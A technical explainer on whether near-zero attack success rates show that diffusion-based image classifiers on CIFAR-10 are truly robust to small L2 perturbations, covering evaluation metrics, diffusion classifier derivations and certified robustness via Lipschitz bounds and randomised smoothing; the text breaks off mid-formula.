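# Adversarial robustness of diffusion-based classifiers on CIFAR-10 under small L2 budgets: robust defence or failed attack?

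## What does a near-zero attack success rate mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The good ones are neural networks, but an attacker can make them return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how defences since then have repeatedly done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

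Diffusion models are neural networks that learn to remove noise from images. Researchers have built defences from them in two ways. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and picks the label under which the model predicts that noise best. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, attacks limited to small changes often have reported success rates close to zero against these systems. This may mean that the systems are robust, or that the attacks failed to find changes that would have fooled them.

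### Small pictures and small changes

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, set aside 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

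*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is a picture x′ that lies within some distance ε of a natural picture x and that the classifier gets wrong. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the true content of the picture, so a frog is still a frog. An attack may aim for one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). The robustness figures in this field mostly concern untargeted attacks.

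The distance that matters here is the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. If δ is the list of 3,072 changes, its length is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²).

By convention, this calculation uses pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. On that scale, switching a single greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of length 1.0, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

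The limit ε is the attacker's budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, fixed the L2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5, and many papers use the same figure. An attacker who spreads it evenly over the whole picture can change each of the 3072 values by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. That is about 2.3 grey levels out of 255, which nobody would see. An attacker can also use the whole budget to shift one colour of one pixel by half its range. Real attacks fall between these extremes, with larger changes where the classifier is sensitive and almost none elsewhere. Some studies allow much less than 0.5, and at the lowest budgets an evenly spread change would vanish when the picture's values are rounded to whole levels.

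Papers also often use an L∞ budget, which is easy to confuse with the L2 budget. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the image, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight grey levels. A perturbation that changes every number by eight levels has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Robust accuracy under one norm is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other.

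### Three percentages

Suppose a test set holds N images and the classifier labels M of them correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Its clean accuracy is M/N. Now an attacker works on those M images and turns S of them into errors without exceeding the budget. The attack success rate is S/M. The classifier still gets M − S images right, and its robust accuracy is (M − S)/N. A line of algebra connects the three:

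robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The identity holds only if images the classifier got wrong before the attack still count as wrong and the classifier is deterministic. The first condition is reasonable, since an attacker can leave those images unchanged. A classifier that draws random numbers may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next without any attack, and Croce and colleagues observe that even the definition of robust accuracy is different in that case.

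Attack success rate and robust accuracy have different denominators. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compute the success rate of untargeted attacks over correctly classified images only. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does the same and warns that the set of images behind the percentage can then differ from model to model. If a classifier is right on only 60% of clean images and no attack changes those correct labels, the attack success rate is zero and robust accuracy is 60%, so the success rate alone would make the classifier look perfect. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers instead count any change of label as a success, whether or not the original label was right.

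*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several defences on 512 CIFAR-10 test images with an L2 budget of 0.5. One defence was a deterministic network that had undergone adversarial training, which means it learned from adversarial examples generated during training. It classified 491 images correctly before the attack (95.90%) and 434 after it (84.77%). The attack therefore caused errors on 57 of the 491 images, a success rate of 11.6%. This agrees with the identity, since 0.959 × (1 − 0.116) is 0.848.

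The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% on clean images and 76.95% under attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 85 of 479 images, or about 17.7%. This figure is approximate because the classifier draws random noise for each prediction. If the attack had succeeded on only 1% of those images, robust accuracy would have been 92.6%, almost eight points above the adversarially trained network. A near-zero success rate at this budget is therefore a very strong claim and deserves more suspicion than a moderate rate.

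### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the classifier. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the network's weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each of the image's 3,072 numbers. The attacker changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises the error, scales the total change back if it exceeds the L2 budget, and repeats.

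Without the weights, an attacker can still submit pictures and see the classifier's output. In a score-based attack, the classifier returns its confidence in each label. If a change lowers the confidence in "frog" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows it helped, and can estimate the gradient from many such observations. In a decision-based attack, the classifier returns only the label, so most small changes give no information because the answer remains "frog" until the picture crosses the boundary into another class. Such attacks need many submissions, or queries, and NIST names reducing their number as the main difficulty of all attacks without inside access. An attacker can also build a substitute model and attack that, which needs few queries or none. Pictures that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

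A white-box attacker can do everything that the others can, so a classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the weaker kinds, but one that withstands the weaker kinds may still fail against a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence as cryptographers judge a cipher, by assuming that the adversary knows how it works. The defender may keep only small, replaceable secrets, such as new random numbers for each prediction. By this standard, a near-zero rate from a decision-based attack is weak evidence by itself. A near-zero rate from a white-box attack is stronger evidence, but only if somebody adapted the attack to that defence. Standard attacks with default settings were developed against older defences and may well perform badly against a new one.

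### Upper and lower bounds

For a given image and deterministic classifier, the smallest perturbation that causes an error has some length r. If an attack finds an adversarial perturbation of length 0.4, then r is at most 0.4, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the perturbed image. If an attack searches within 0.5 and finds nothing, r may be greater than 0.5, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls attacks "best-effort methods" because they put an upper limit on r but cannot show that the limit is tight. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label.

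The same holds for a whole test set. The true robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation of 3,072 numbers, and for the usual norms the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What one can do is close in from two sides. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack could only lower it. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound. (Some authors count errors instead of correct answers, which swaps the two. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) adversarial examples give the lower bound on error and proofs the upper one.)

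Proven and measured robust accuracy can be nearly equal. The RobustBench leaderboard for the L∞ budget of 8/255 lists a small network that is proven robust on 32.24% of test images and has a measured robust accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The network gives up clean accuracy for this, reaching only 44.73%. An ordinary network without any defence classifies 94.78% of images correctly when they are clean and 0.0% under attack. The 0.0% needs no proof, because the attack found an error for every image.

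For most defences, we have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it substantially. k-Winners-Take-All, on the same leaderboard, has 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard set of attacks and 7.40% under a more persistent one. Defensive distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's softened outputs, is an older, classic case. It cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the distilled networks, so the near-zero rate, though reported in good faith, was almost no evidence of robustness.

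Chen and colleagues' figures also give only a lower bound on their diffusion classifier's vulnerability. Their attack produced errors on about 17.7% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. If another attack on the same classifier, with the same images and budget, succeeded on only 1%, it would have missed nearly all of the adversarial examples that the first one found, so averaging the two rates would understate the vulnerability.

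### Two readings

A near-zero attack success rate can mean that almost no image has an adversarial example within the budget, or that such examples exist and the attack missed them. The rate is the same in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them. Both explanations can also apply to the same classifier, which may be robust on easy images and only appear robust on others.

An attack can fail for several reasons. The classifier's gradients may point in useless directions even though adversarial examples lie close by, a problem called gradient masking. Randomness in the classifier's outputs may hide the small differences that an attack uses to tell a good step from a bad one. A decision-based attack may run out of queries while its best adversarial example is still too far from the original image. Or the budget may be so small that even an undefended classifier would withstand the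 attack. In that case, there may be no adversarial examples within the budget, so the low success rate can be accurate without being evidence that the defence works.

Diffusion-based systems are more exposed to these problems than most. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation procedure for each input. They argue that such designs often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness, and that no single standard attack deals with them reliably. They accept that randomness can bring real, even provable, robustness, and they promise to relax the rules if a dependable test appears. Diffusion purification draws fresh noise for every image, and diffusion classifiers usually do too, so the second exclusion applies to them. Chen and colleagues also propose a stronger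 version of their classifier that first runs a short optimisation on the input, so the third exclusion applies to it as well. The robustness figures for systems like these come mostly from attacks that research groups assembled themselves, often the same groups that proposed the defence, so a reader has to judge the attack as carefully as the classifier.

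## How does a diffusion model classify an image?

A diffusion classifier uses a model of what pictures look like under each label and picks the label under which the given picture is most probable, whereas an ordinary classifier learns to go directly from a picture to a label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, proposed the method in the same month. Both groups used models that generate pictures from text descriptions, such as Stable Diffusion. They added noise to a photograph and measured how well the model could remove it when the description was "a photo of a dog", then "a photo of a cat", and so on. They called this zero-shot classification because nobody had trained the models to classify. For CIFAR-10, some diffusion models take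 one of the ten class labels directly, so no text descriptions are needed.

### Adding noise and predicting it

A diffusion model combines a fixed procedure that destroys a picture with a trained network that can help restore it. The fixed procedure, the forward process, adds a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps, usually 1,000. Gaussian noise is an independent random number from a bell curve for each of the picture's 3,072 values. Step t turns the previous picture into

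x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · (fresh noise),

where β_t is a small number from a fixed schedule. A sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so there is a shortcut from the original picture x to any step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z.

In this formula, z is a single noise image and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. (Most papers write the noise as ε, which is also the usual letter for the attacker's budget.) ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0. When it reaches 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of 0.71, and by the last step almost none of the picture remains.

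The network receives the noisy picture x_t, the step number t and a label y, and returns an estimate ẑ(x_t, t, y) of the noise. In training, a program takes a picture with its true label, draws a random step and random noise z, mixes the noise into the picture, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖z − ẑ(x_t, t, y)‖². Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean picture, because either can be calculated from the other, given x_t and t. Some papers therefore measure the error on the picture instead, which only changes how much each step counts.

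To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, which is called the reverse process. A diffusion classifier instead adds noise to the picture it is classifying, makes a single prediction at each noise level and records the error.

The label helps with the guess by indicating what the picture under the noise should show. If the picture shows a frog, the label "frog" lets the network separate the frog's outline from random blotches fairly well. With the label "truck", the network will mistake some of the frog for noise and some of the noise for parts of a truck, so its error will usually be larger. How much the label matters depends on the noise level. When Li and colleagues classified pictures of pets using one step at a time, accuracy was highest at around step 500 of 1,000. This is plausibly because a lightly noised picture is easy to restore without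 any label, while a heavily noised one has too little left for the label to match.

### From prediction errors to a label

The classifier needs p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x. The diffusion model describes p(x | y), the probability of the picture given the label. (For pictures this is strictly a probability density.) Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) p(k),

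where the sum runs over all labels k. The prior p(y) is how common a label is before anyone looks at the picture. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many pictures of each class, so every prior is 1/10 and they all cancel.

That leaves p(x | y), which nobody can compute exactly. It would take an integral over every path by which the reverse process might lead from pure noise to this picture, and each path consists of T noisy images. But one can rewrite the integral as an average over the noisy images that the forward process q produces, and then put a lower limit on it:

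log p(x | y) = log E_q[ p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x) ] ≥ E_q[ log ( p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x) ) ].

E_q means the average over q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the variational lower bound, also known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. It splits into one term per step, and nearly every term compares two Gaussian distributions, one from the forward process and one from the model. Their spreads are fixed, so the comparison depends only on the squared distance between their centres, which is proportional to the squared error in guessing the noise. The result is

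log p(x | y) ≥ −e_y + C, where e_y = Σ_t w_t · E_z‖z − ẑ(x_t, t, y)‖².

The w_t are positive weights, and C is the same for every label once one drops a small term for the last denoising step, as Li and colleagues do. Putting −e_y + C in place of log p(x | y) in Bayes' theorem makes C cancel as well:

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−e_y) / Σ_k exp(−e_k).

This is a softmax, the formula that also turns an ordinary network's raw outputs into probabilities. The label with the smallest total error wins.

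The derivation uses a lower bound in place of the true value. This does not affect the classification if the gap between the two is the same for every label, but training does not guarantee that. If the gap is larger for "cat" than for "dog", the classifier will be biased towards "dog".

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tried several sets of weights with one diffusion model on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The weights from the derivation gave a clean accuracy of 44.53%, equal weights gave 85.76%, and the weights that the model's designers had used in training gave 94.92%. Li and colleagues also found that departing from the training weights reduced accuracy. So Bayes' theorem explains the form of the classifier, but the version people use is partly a heuristic, and its accuracy isn't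 evidence that it computes the probabilities in the theorem.

### An example with three labels

Suppose there are only three labels and three noise levels, and the picture shows a cat. The weighted errors below are invented for this example.

| Noise level | cat | dog | frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Middle | 6.0 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| High | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Total | 20.0 | 21.0 | 24.0 |

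Subtracting 20 from each total simplifies the arithmetic without changing the softmax result. The three exponentials are then exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−4) = 0.018, which add up to 1.386. Dividing each by 1.386 gives 72% for cat, 27% for dog and 1% for frog.

The classifier's answer depends only on the differences in denoising error between labels, so an attacker who raised the error equally under all three labels would not change it. The attacker has to close the gap of 1.0 between cat and dog instead.

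The percentages also depend on the scale of the errors. If all the errors are divided by ten, the same picture is classified as 39% cat, 35% dog and 26% frog. The label is the same, but the confidence is almost gone. Chen and colleagues use this kind of scaling in their certification paper, where they divide the total by the number of pixel values times the number of steps. The scale affects how easily a score-based attacker, who sees these percentages, can detect progress, while a decision-based attacker sees only "cat" at either scale.

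Real errors also change from run to run, because each run draws new noise. Li and colleagues measured the error for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog under two descriptions, "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", with four different noise images. The error varied widely between noise images, but the difference between the two breeds was much steadier. In the example, separate noise for each label might give totals of 22.6 for cat and 20.3 for dog, so the classifier would wrongly choose "dog" by chance. With the same noise for every label, the totals might be 23.4, 24.1 and 27.6, all higher than before but with cat still the lowest. Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples they needed on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, by a factor of roughly 100.

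The noise may also make the classifier more robust, since it can mask a small perturbation. Suppose one adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise then has an L2 length of about 27.7, some 55 times the usual attack budget of 0.5, but this ratio overstates the protection because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions. Along the one direction the attacker chose, its typical size is only 0.5, the same as the perturbation. The perturbation is therefore only partly hidden from the network at that noise level, and it stands out more at lower levels.

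### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues turned this method into a defence, the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Li and colleagues' basic algorithm draws both the step and the noise at random for each measurement. The robust version goes through all T steps in order and draws one noise image for each, so the choice of steps is no longer random. One draw gives only a crude estimate of the average error at its noise level, but the total combines many draws, so much of the random variation averages out.

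Chen and colleagues also added a stage before classification, which they call likelihood maximisation. The diffusion model learned from natural pictures, and its estimates may be poor for a picture that an attacker has pushed away from them. So the defence first looks for a nearby picture x̂ that the model considers more probable, without reference to any label:

minimise E_{t,z}[ w_t ‖z − ẑ(x̂_t, t)‖² ] over x̂, with no value of x̂ more than 8/255 away from x.

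It does this in five steps. Each step draws one random noise level and one noise image, and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the error. It then shifts the picture in the direction that lowers the error and pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than 8/255 from its input value. The classifier then labels the resulting picture.

This stage runs the same kind of search as a white-box attacker, but with the opposite aim. The limit of 8/255 applies to the defence and is separate from the attacker's budget. In L2 terms, it lets the defence move an image more than three times as far as an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can. However, the defence has only five steps in which to search, and each relies on a single random draw. The stage also makes exact gradients harder for an attacker to compute, because each step already uses a gradient and the attacker must compute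 gradients of gradients.

The basic classifier still needs a lot of computation, because it runs the network once for every step and every label, which is T × K evaluations for T steps and K labels. Chen and colleagues reduced this with a multi-head network, which takes one noisy picture and returns a noise prediction for each of the ten labels at once. They trained it by distillation, which means training it to imitate the predictions of an existing diffusion model. Because all labels share the same noisy picture, the multi-head network also gives the steadier comparison that Li and colleagues wanted. The table gives the computation required for N = 5 steps of likelihood maximisation, K = 10 and T = 1,000, a setting that the same group uses on CIFAR-10 in its certification paper.

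| Version | Network evaluations per image | With T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic diffusion classifier | T × K | 10,000 |
| With likelihood maximisation | N + T × K | 10,005 |
| With likelihood maximisation and multi-head network | N + T | 1,005 |

Likelihood maximisation adds very little computation, even though each step also computes a gradient. The multi-head network cuts the total almost tenfold, but it has to be trained first.

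Both of the original papers also reduce computation by dropping unlikely labels early. Even so, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on one graphics card to classify a picture from the pets dataset, and about 1,000 seconds for one from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Another option is to use fewer steps. Chen and colleagues report in the certification paper that as few as eight were enough to keep clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, provided that all labels shared the same noisy pictures. That would bring the basic classifier down to 80 evaluations. But summing over eight noise images averages out much less randomness than summing over 1,000, so borderline pictures will change label more often from run to run.

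The amount of computation matters for judging robustness because an attack has to run the classifier many times. An attack that submits 10,000 versions of one picture needs about ten million network evaluations with the multi-head network, and 100 million without it. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, complain that this much computation makes it difficult to fully test diffusion-based defences under strong attacks. A research group with limited computing resources has to test fewer pictures or shorten the attack, and a shorter attack tends to succeed less often.

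### Where the randomness comes from

The Robust Diffusion Classifier has three sources of randomness. At each of its five steps, likelihood maximisation draws a random noise level and a noise image. The classifier then draws a noise image for every step t. With 1,000 steps and shared noise, one prediction uses about three million random numbers. Some other versions, such as Li and colleagues' basic algorithm, also choose the classifier's steps at random. Early elimination of labels adds no random numbers, but it means an unlucky draw can permanently remove the correct label. Everything else, including the network's weights and the softmax, is fixed.

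If a programmer resets the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, the classifier uses the same noise each time, and a given picture always gets the same label and percentages (apart from tiny rounding differences between machines). The classifier is then deterministic, so the identity that links robust accuracy to attack success rate holds exactly, and a decision-based attacker can trust that a change in the label comes from a change in the picture.

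Fixing the seed makes one set of noise images part of the classifier, along with any errors that set causes, so it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. A different seed gives a slightly different classifier, and an adversarial example that works against one may fail against the other. Using more draws brings the estimate closer to the average in the formula. Quadrupling the number of independent draws halves the typical random error.

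If the program sets the random seed only once, at startup, successive predictions still use different noise, so the same image can get two different labels within one attack. The same can happen if the program processes images in batches and an image's noise depends on its place in the batch. A paper that mentions a fixed seed may therefore have tested either a deterministic classifier or a random one in a repeatable experiment.

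### Three designs that share a name

Authors describe at least three different designs as diffusion-based, and results for one of them don't carry over to the others.

A diffusion classifier uses the diffusion model itself to label the image, by comparing errors as described above. The model must accept labels as input.

In diffusion purification, the diffusion model only cleans the picture and a separate classifier labels it, so the diffusion model needs no labels. The initial noise is random, and the reverse process commonly adds more at each step. Mei and colleagues report that one such system, DiffPure, uses 14.26 trillion arithmetic operations per picture, nearly 13,000 times the 1.12 billion used by a ResNet-18, a common small classifier. Like purification, the Robust Diffusion Classifier's likelihood maximisation alters the picture first, but a diffusion classifier then chooses the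 label.

The third design uses the diffusion model as a source of features, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its output. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to each picture at one fixed level, pass it through a diffusion model once, and train a small ordinary classifier on the numbers from one layer, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. This takes far less computation than the other two designs but is also less accurate, with 71% to 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their main comparison of attacks. The results under attack are hard to interpret. One version kept 49% accuracy against a standard 20-step gradient attack, but only 5% against AutoAttack, a widely used set of several attacks. Another version kept 44% against an attack called APGD and 56% against AutoAttack, although AutoAttack includes APGD.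 A set of attacks can't do worse than one of its members on the same pictures with the same settings, so either the conditions differed or the random noise affected the count.

Mei and colleagues' image-to-image diffusion classifier translates the picture into one of ten fixed patterns, one per class, and picks the class whose pattern is nearest to the output. Despite its name, it doesn't compare errors between labels.

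The distinction also affects which mistakes to expect. Purification and diffusion-feature methods both make the final decision with a discriminative classifier, which learns only to tell labels apart. It can therefore rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the label in the training pictures. For instance, when trained on celebrity photographs with very few blond men, it tends to use "man" as a sign of "not blond". A diffusion classifier is generative and is trained to predict the whole picture, so it can't rely on the shortcut alone.

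There is good evidence that this makes a difference. Clark and Jaini tested models on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the right answer was the shape, Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, made less than half as many errors as CLIP, a widely used discriminative model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets where shortcuts fail at test time, and the generative ones did best on all five. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, a diffusion classifier was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best discriminative method. The study trained its models from scratch on the same data, so extra training pictures can't explain this advantage, though they might explain Imagen's.

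A perturbation that fools an ordinary network should therefore often fail to fool a diffusion classifier. That would weaken attacks that rely on a substitute model, but not necessarily attacks aimed at the diffusion classifier itself. Li, Kumar and Pathak point out that earlier studies found that adversarial robustness did not carry over to robustness against changed data, and there is no obvious reason to expect transfer in the other direction. An attacker looks for any change that closes the gap between two labels, and a small change may still do so even when the classifier uses the whole picture.

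## What has been proved about resistance to small L2 perturbations?

A proof of robustness covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. Most of the theory for diffusion classifiers comes from Chen and colleagues. They first worked out how a perfect diffusion model would classify, in their paper on the Robust Diffusion Classifier. In their later certification paper, they proved that one version using a trained model keeps the right label on about 70% of CIFAR-10 test images under any attack within an L2 budget of 0.5. That version takes a great deal of computation to run, and it isn't the classifier people usually attack.

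### A perfect diffusion model

Training pushes a diffusion model to reduce its error in predicting noise. Chen and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the smallest possible error on a given set of pictures, and they derived a formula for it. Suppose the optimal model receives a noisy picture x_t and the label "frog". Any frog in the set might be the picture under the noise, though some are likelier than others. The model weights each frog x⁽ⁱ⁾ by the probability sᵢ that x_t came from it, and predicts the weighted average of the noise that each frog would imply. When one puts this prediction into the classifier's formula, the random noise cancels, and the error for label y becomes

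e_y = E_{t,z}[ ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖ Σᵢ sᵢ (x − x⁽ⁱ⁾) ‖² ],

where the sum runs over the pictures with label y and the weights sᵢ add up to 1. In other words, the classifier compares the input with a weighted average of real examples of each class and picks the class whose average is closest. The factor in front is largest when there is little noise. At those noise levels nearly all the weight falls on the single nearest picture.

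Chen and colleagues attacked this classifier with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 and measured a robust accuracy of 100%. Their trained diffusion classifier scored 76.95% in the same test. They took the difference as support for their hypothesis that accurate probabilities make a classifier robust.

However, they define the optimum over the training and test sets together, so the optimal classifier contains the original of every test picture with its correct label. After an attack with a budget of 0.5, that original is still at most 0.5 away. A picture of another class could only be nearer if it were within 1.0 of the original, a difference of under five grey levels per value if spread evenly. A photograph of a truck is hardly ever that similar to one of a frog. A lookup table of the test set would do about as well, so the 100% is little evidence about trained models, which have never seen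 the test pictures.

Fitting the training set perfectly would not help either. The model would then apply the same formula to the training pictures alone and label a new photograph by its distance from them in raw pixel values, which is a poor way to recognise objects. Trained diffusion models do well on new pictures because they generalise, which means departing from this optimum. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model's error on adversarial examples was much larger than the optimal model's, and suggested that a better diffusion model would help. A better model may help, but we cannot estimate by how much from the optimal classifier.

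### A limit on the slope

For a trained model, one can try to show that its scores never change quickly. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d, so L is a limit on the slope everywhere. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such a limit yields a certified radius. Suppose the leading label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. A perturbation of length r can lower the first by at most L × r and raise the second by at most L × r. The leader stays ahead as long as

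r < (p_A − p_B) / (2L).

Nearly every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but nobody knows its exact value after training. The easy way to estimate it is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers, but the result is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful.

Diffusion classifiers have an advantage here because they add noise before the network sees the picture. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of possible noisy pictures by δ. If δ is short compared with the noise, the old cloud and the new one largely overlap, so the average error can't change much, however erratic the network is. From this, Chen and colleagues derived the bound

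L ≤ 1/(2√2) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t,

where D is 3,072, w_t is the weight of step t, and σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise at that step, measured on the scale of the pixel values. The number of pixels hardly matters, since 2/√D is only 0.04. The noise levels and their weights matter a great deal.

The resulting certificates are weak. Even with total confidence (p_A = 1 and p_B = 0), the radius is only about 0.39, so this method can't certify any image at the usual budget of 0.5. With the classifier's original weights, Chen and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.0002. The smallest possible change to a stored image, one grey level in one colour value, has a length of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is roughly twenty times that radius. A certificate of that size therefore covers no stored image other than the original.

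The main text of the certification paper reports a better average, 0.156, but for an altered classifier. Chen and colleagues set the weights to zero at all noise levels up to 0.5, so the classifier judged only heavily noised pictures. Equal weights at all levels gave an average of 0.009. More noise flattens the slope but also hides more of the picture, and they warn that the true robustness may fall even as the provable part rises.

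They also searched the CIFAR-10 test set for the steepest slope, and the steepest they found was below 0.02. The proven limit is about 1.3, so it is probably very loose. But the search can miss steeper places, just as an attack can miss adversarial examples. A gentle slope is also little evidence of robustness unless the gap between the labels is large, and this paper's scaling of the errors shrinks the slope and the gap together. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a model may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. The plain diffusion classifier could be such a model.

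### Voting on noisy copies

The slope bound is weak because it assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from the picture to the adversarial example. Randomised smoothing instead measures how consistently each picture gets the same label under noise. Any classifier can serve as the base classifier, which labels many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The method returns the most common label.

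Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner of this vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the winner and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the distribution below it. People usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) and requires p_A to be more than one half.

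Geometrically, the short formula describes the worst case for the defender, in which the boundary between the labels is flat and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If 97.7% of the noisy copies lie on the correct side, the picture at their centre is two standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. The attacker has to move it that far before the vote falls to half. By the theorem, no other shape of boundary lets the attacker do this with a smaller move.

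p_A has to be estimated from a sample, and the true share may be lower than the sample share. The standard procedure therefore uses a lower confidence limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which exceeds the true share in at most 0.1% of cases at the usual setting. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,800 out of 10,000 copies get the label "frog". The limit is then about 0.975, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.96, or 0.49, which is too small to certify the image at 0.5. Using the sample share of 0.98 instead would give a radius of 0.25 × 2.05, or 0.51.

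The sample size also caps the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25. Certifying a larger radius takes many more votes or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10 for a method in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy in one step and an ordinary classifier then labels it. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test pictures that get the correct label with a certificate of at least that radius.

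| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% |

The zero in the first row comes from the cap of 0.80 and is not evidence that the classifier fails at 1.0.

This voting is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 votes per image takes more than 1,500 GPU hours.

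### Diffusion classifiers for noisy pictures

The plain diffusion classifier can't be used as the base classifier because it is designed for clean pictures. If the input is already noisy, a good model removes that noise too, so the restored picture differs from the input whichever label is used. To solve this, Chen and colleagues used the fact that a copy with noise σ looks exactly like a picture partway through the forward process, at a point they called τ. They derived a lower bound on log p(x_τ | y), the log-probability of the noisy picture given label y, using only the steps after τ. Bayes' theorem then gives the label as before. They call such classifiers noised diffusion classifiers.

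Their first version follows the derivation exactly. At each later step, it compares where the forward process would put the previous picture with where the model would put it under label y. The best weights for these comparisons are unknown, and the weights from the derivation did badly, as they also did for the plain classifier. The second version uses an approximation. It cleans the noisy copy once without any label, giving a picture h(x_τ). It then adds more noise to the copy, restores it under each label, and measures the distance between the two results:

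e_y = Σ_{t>τ} w_t ‖h(x_τ) − h(x_t, y)‖².

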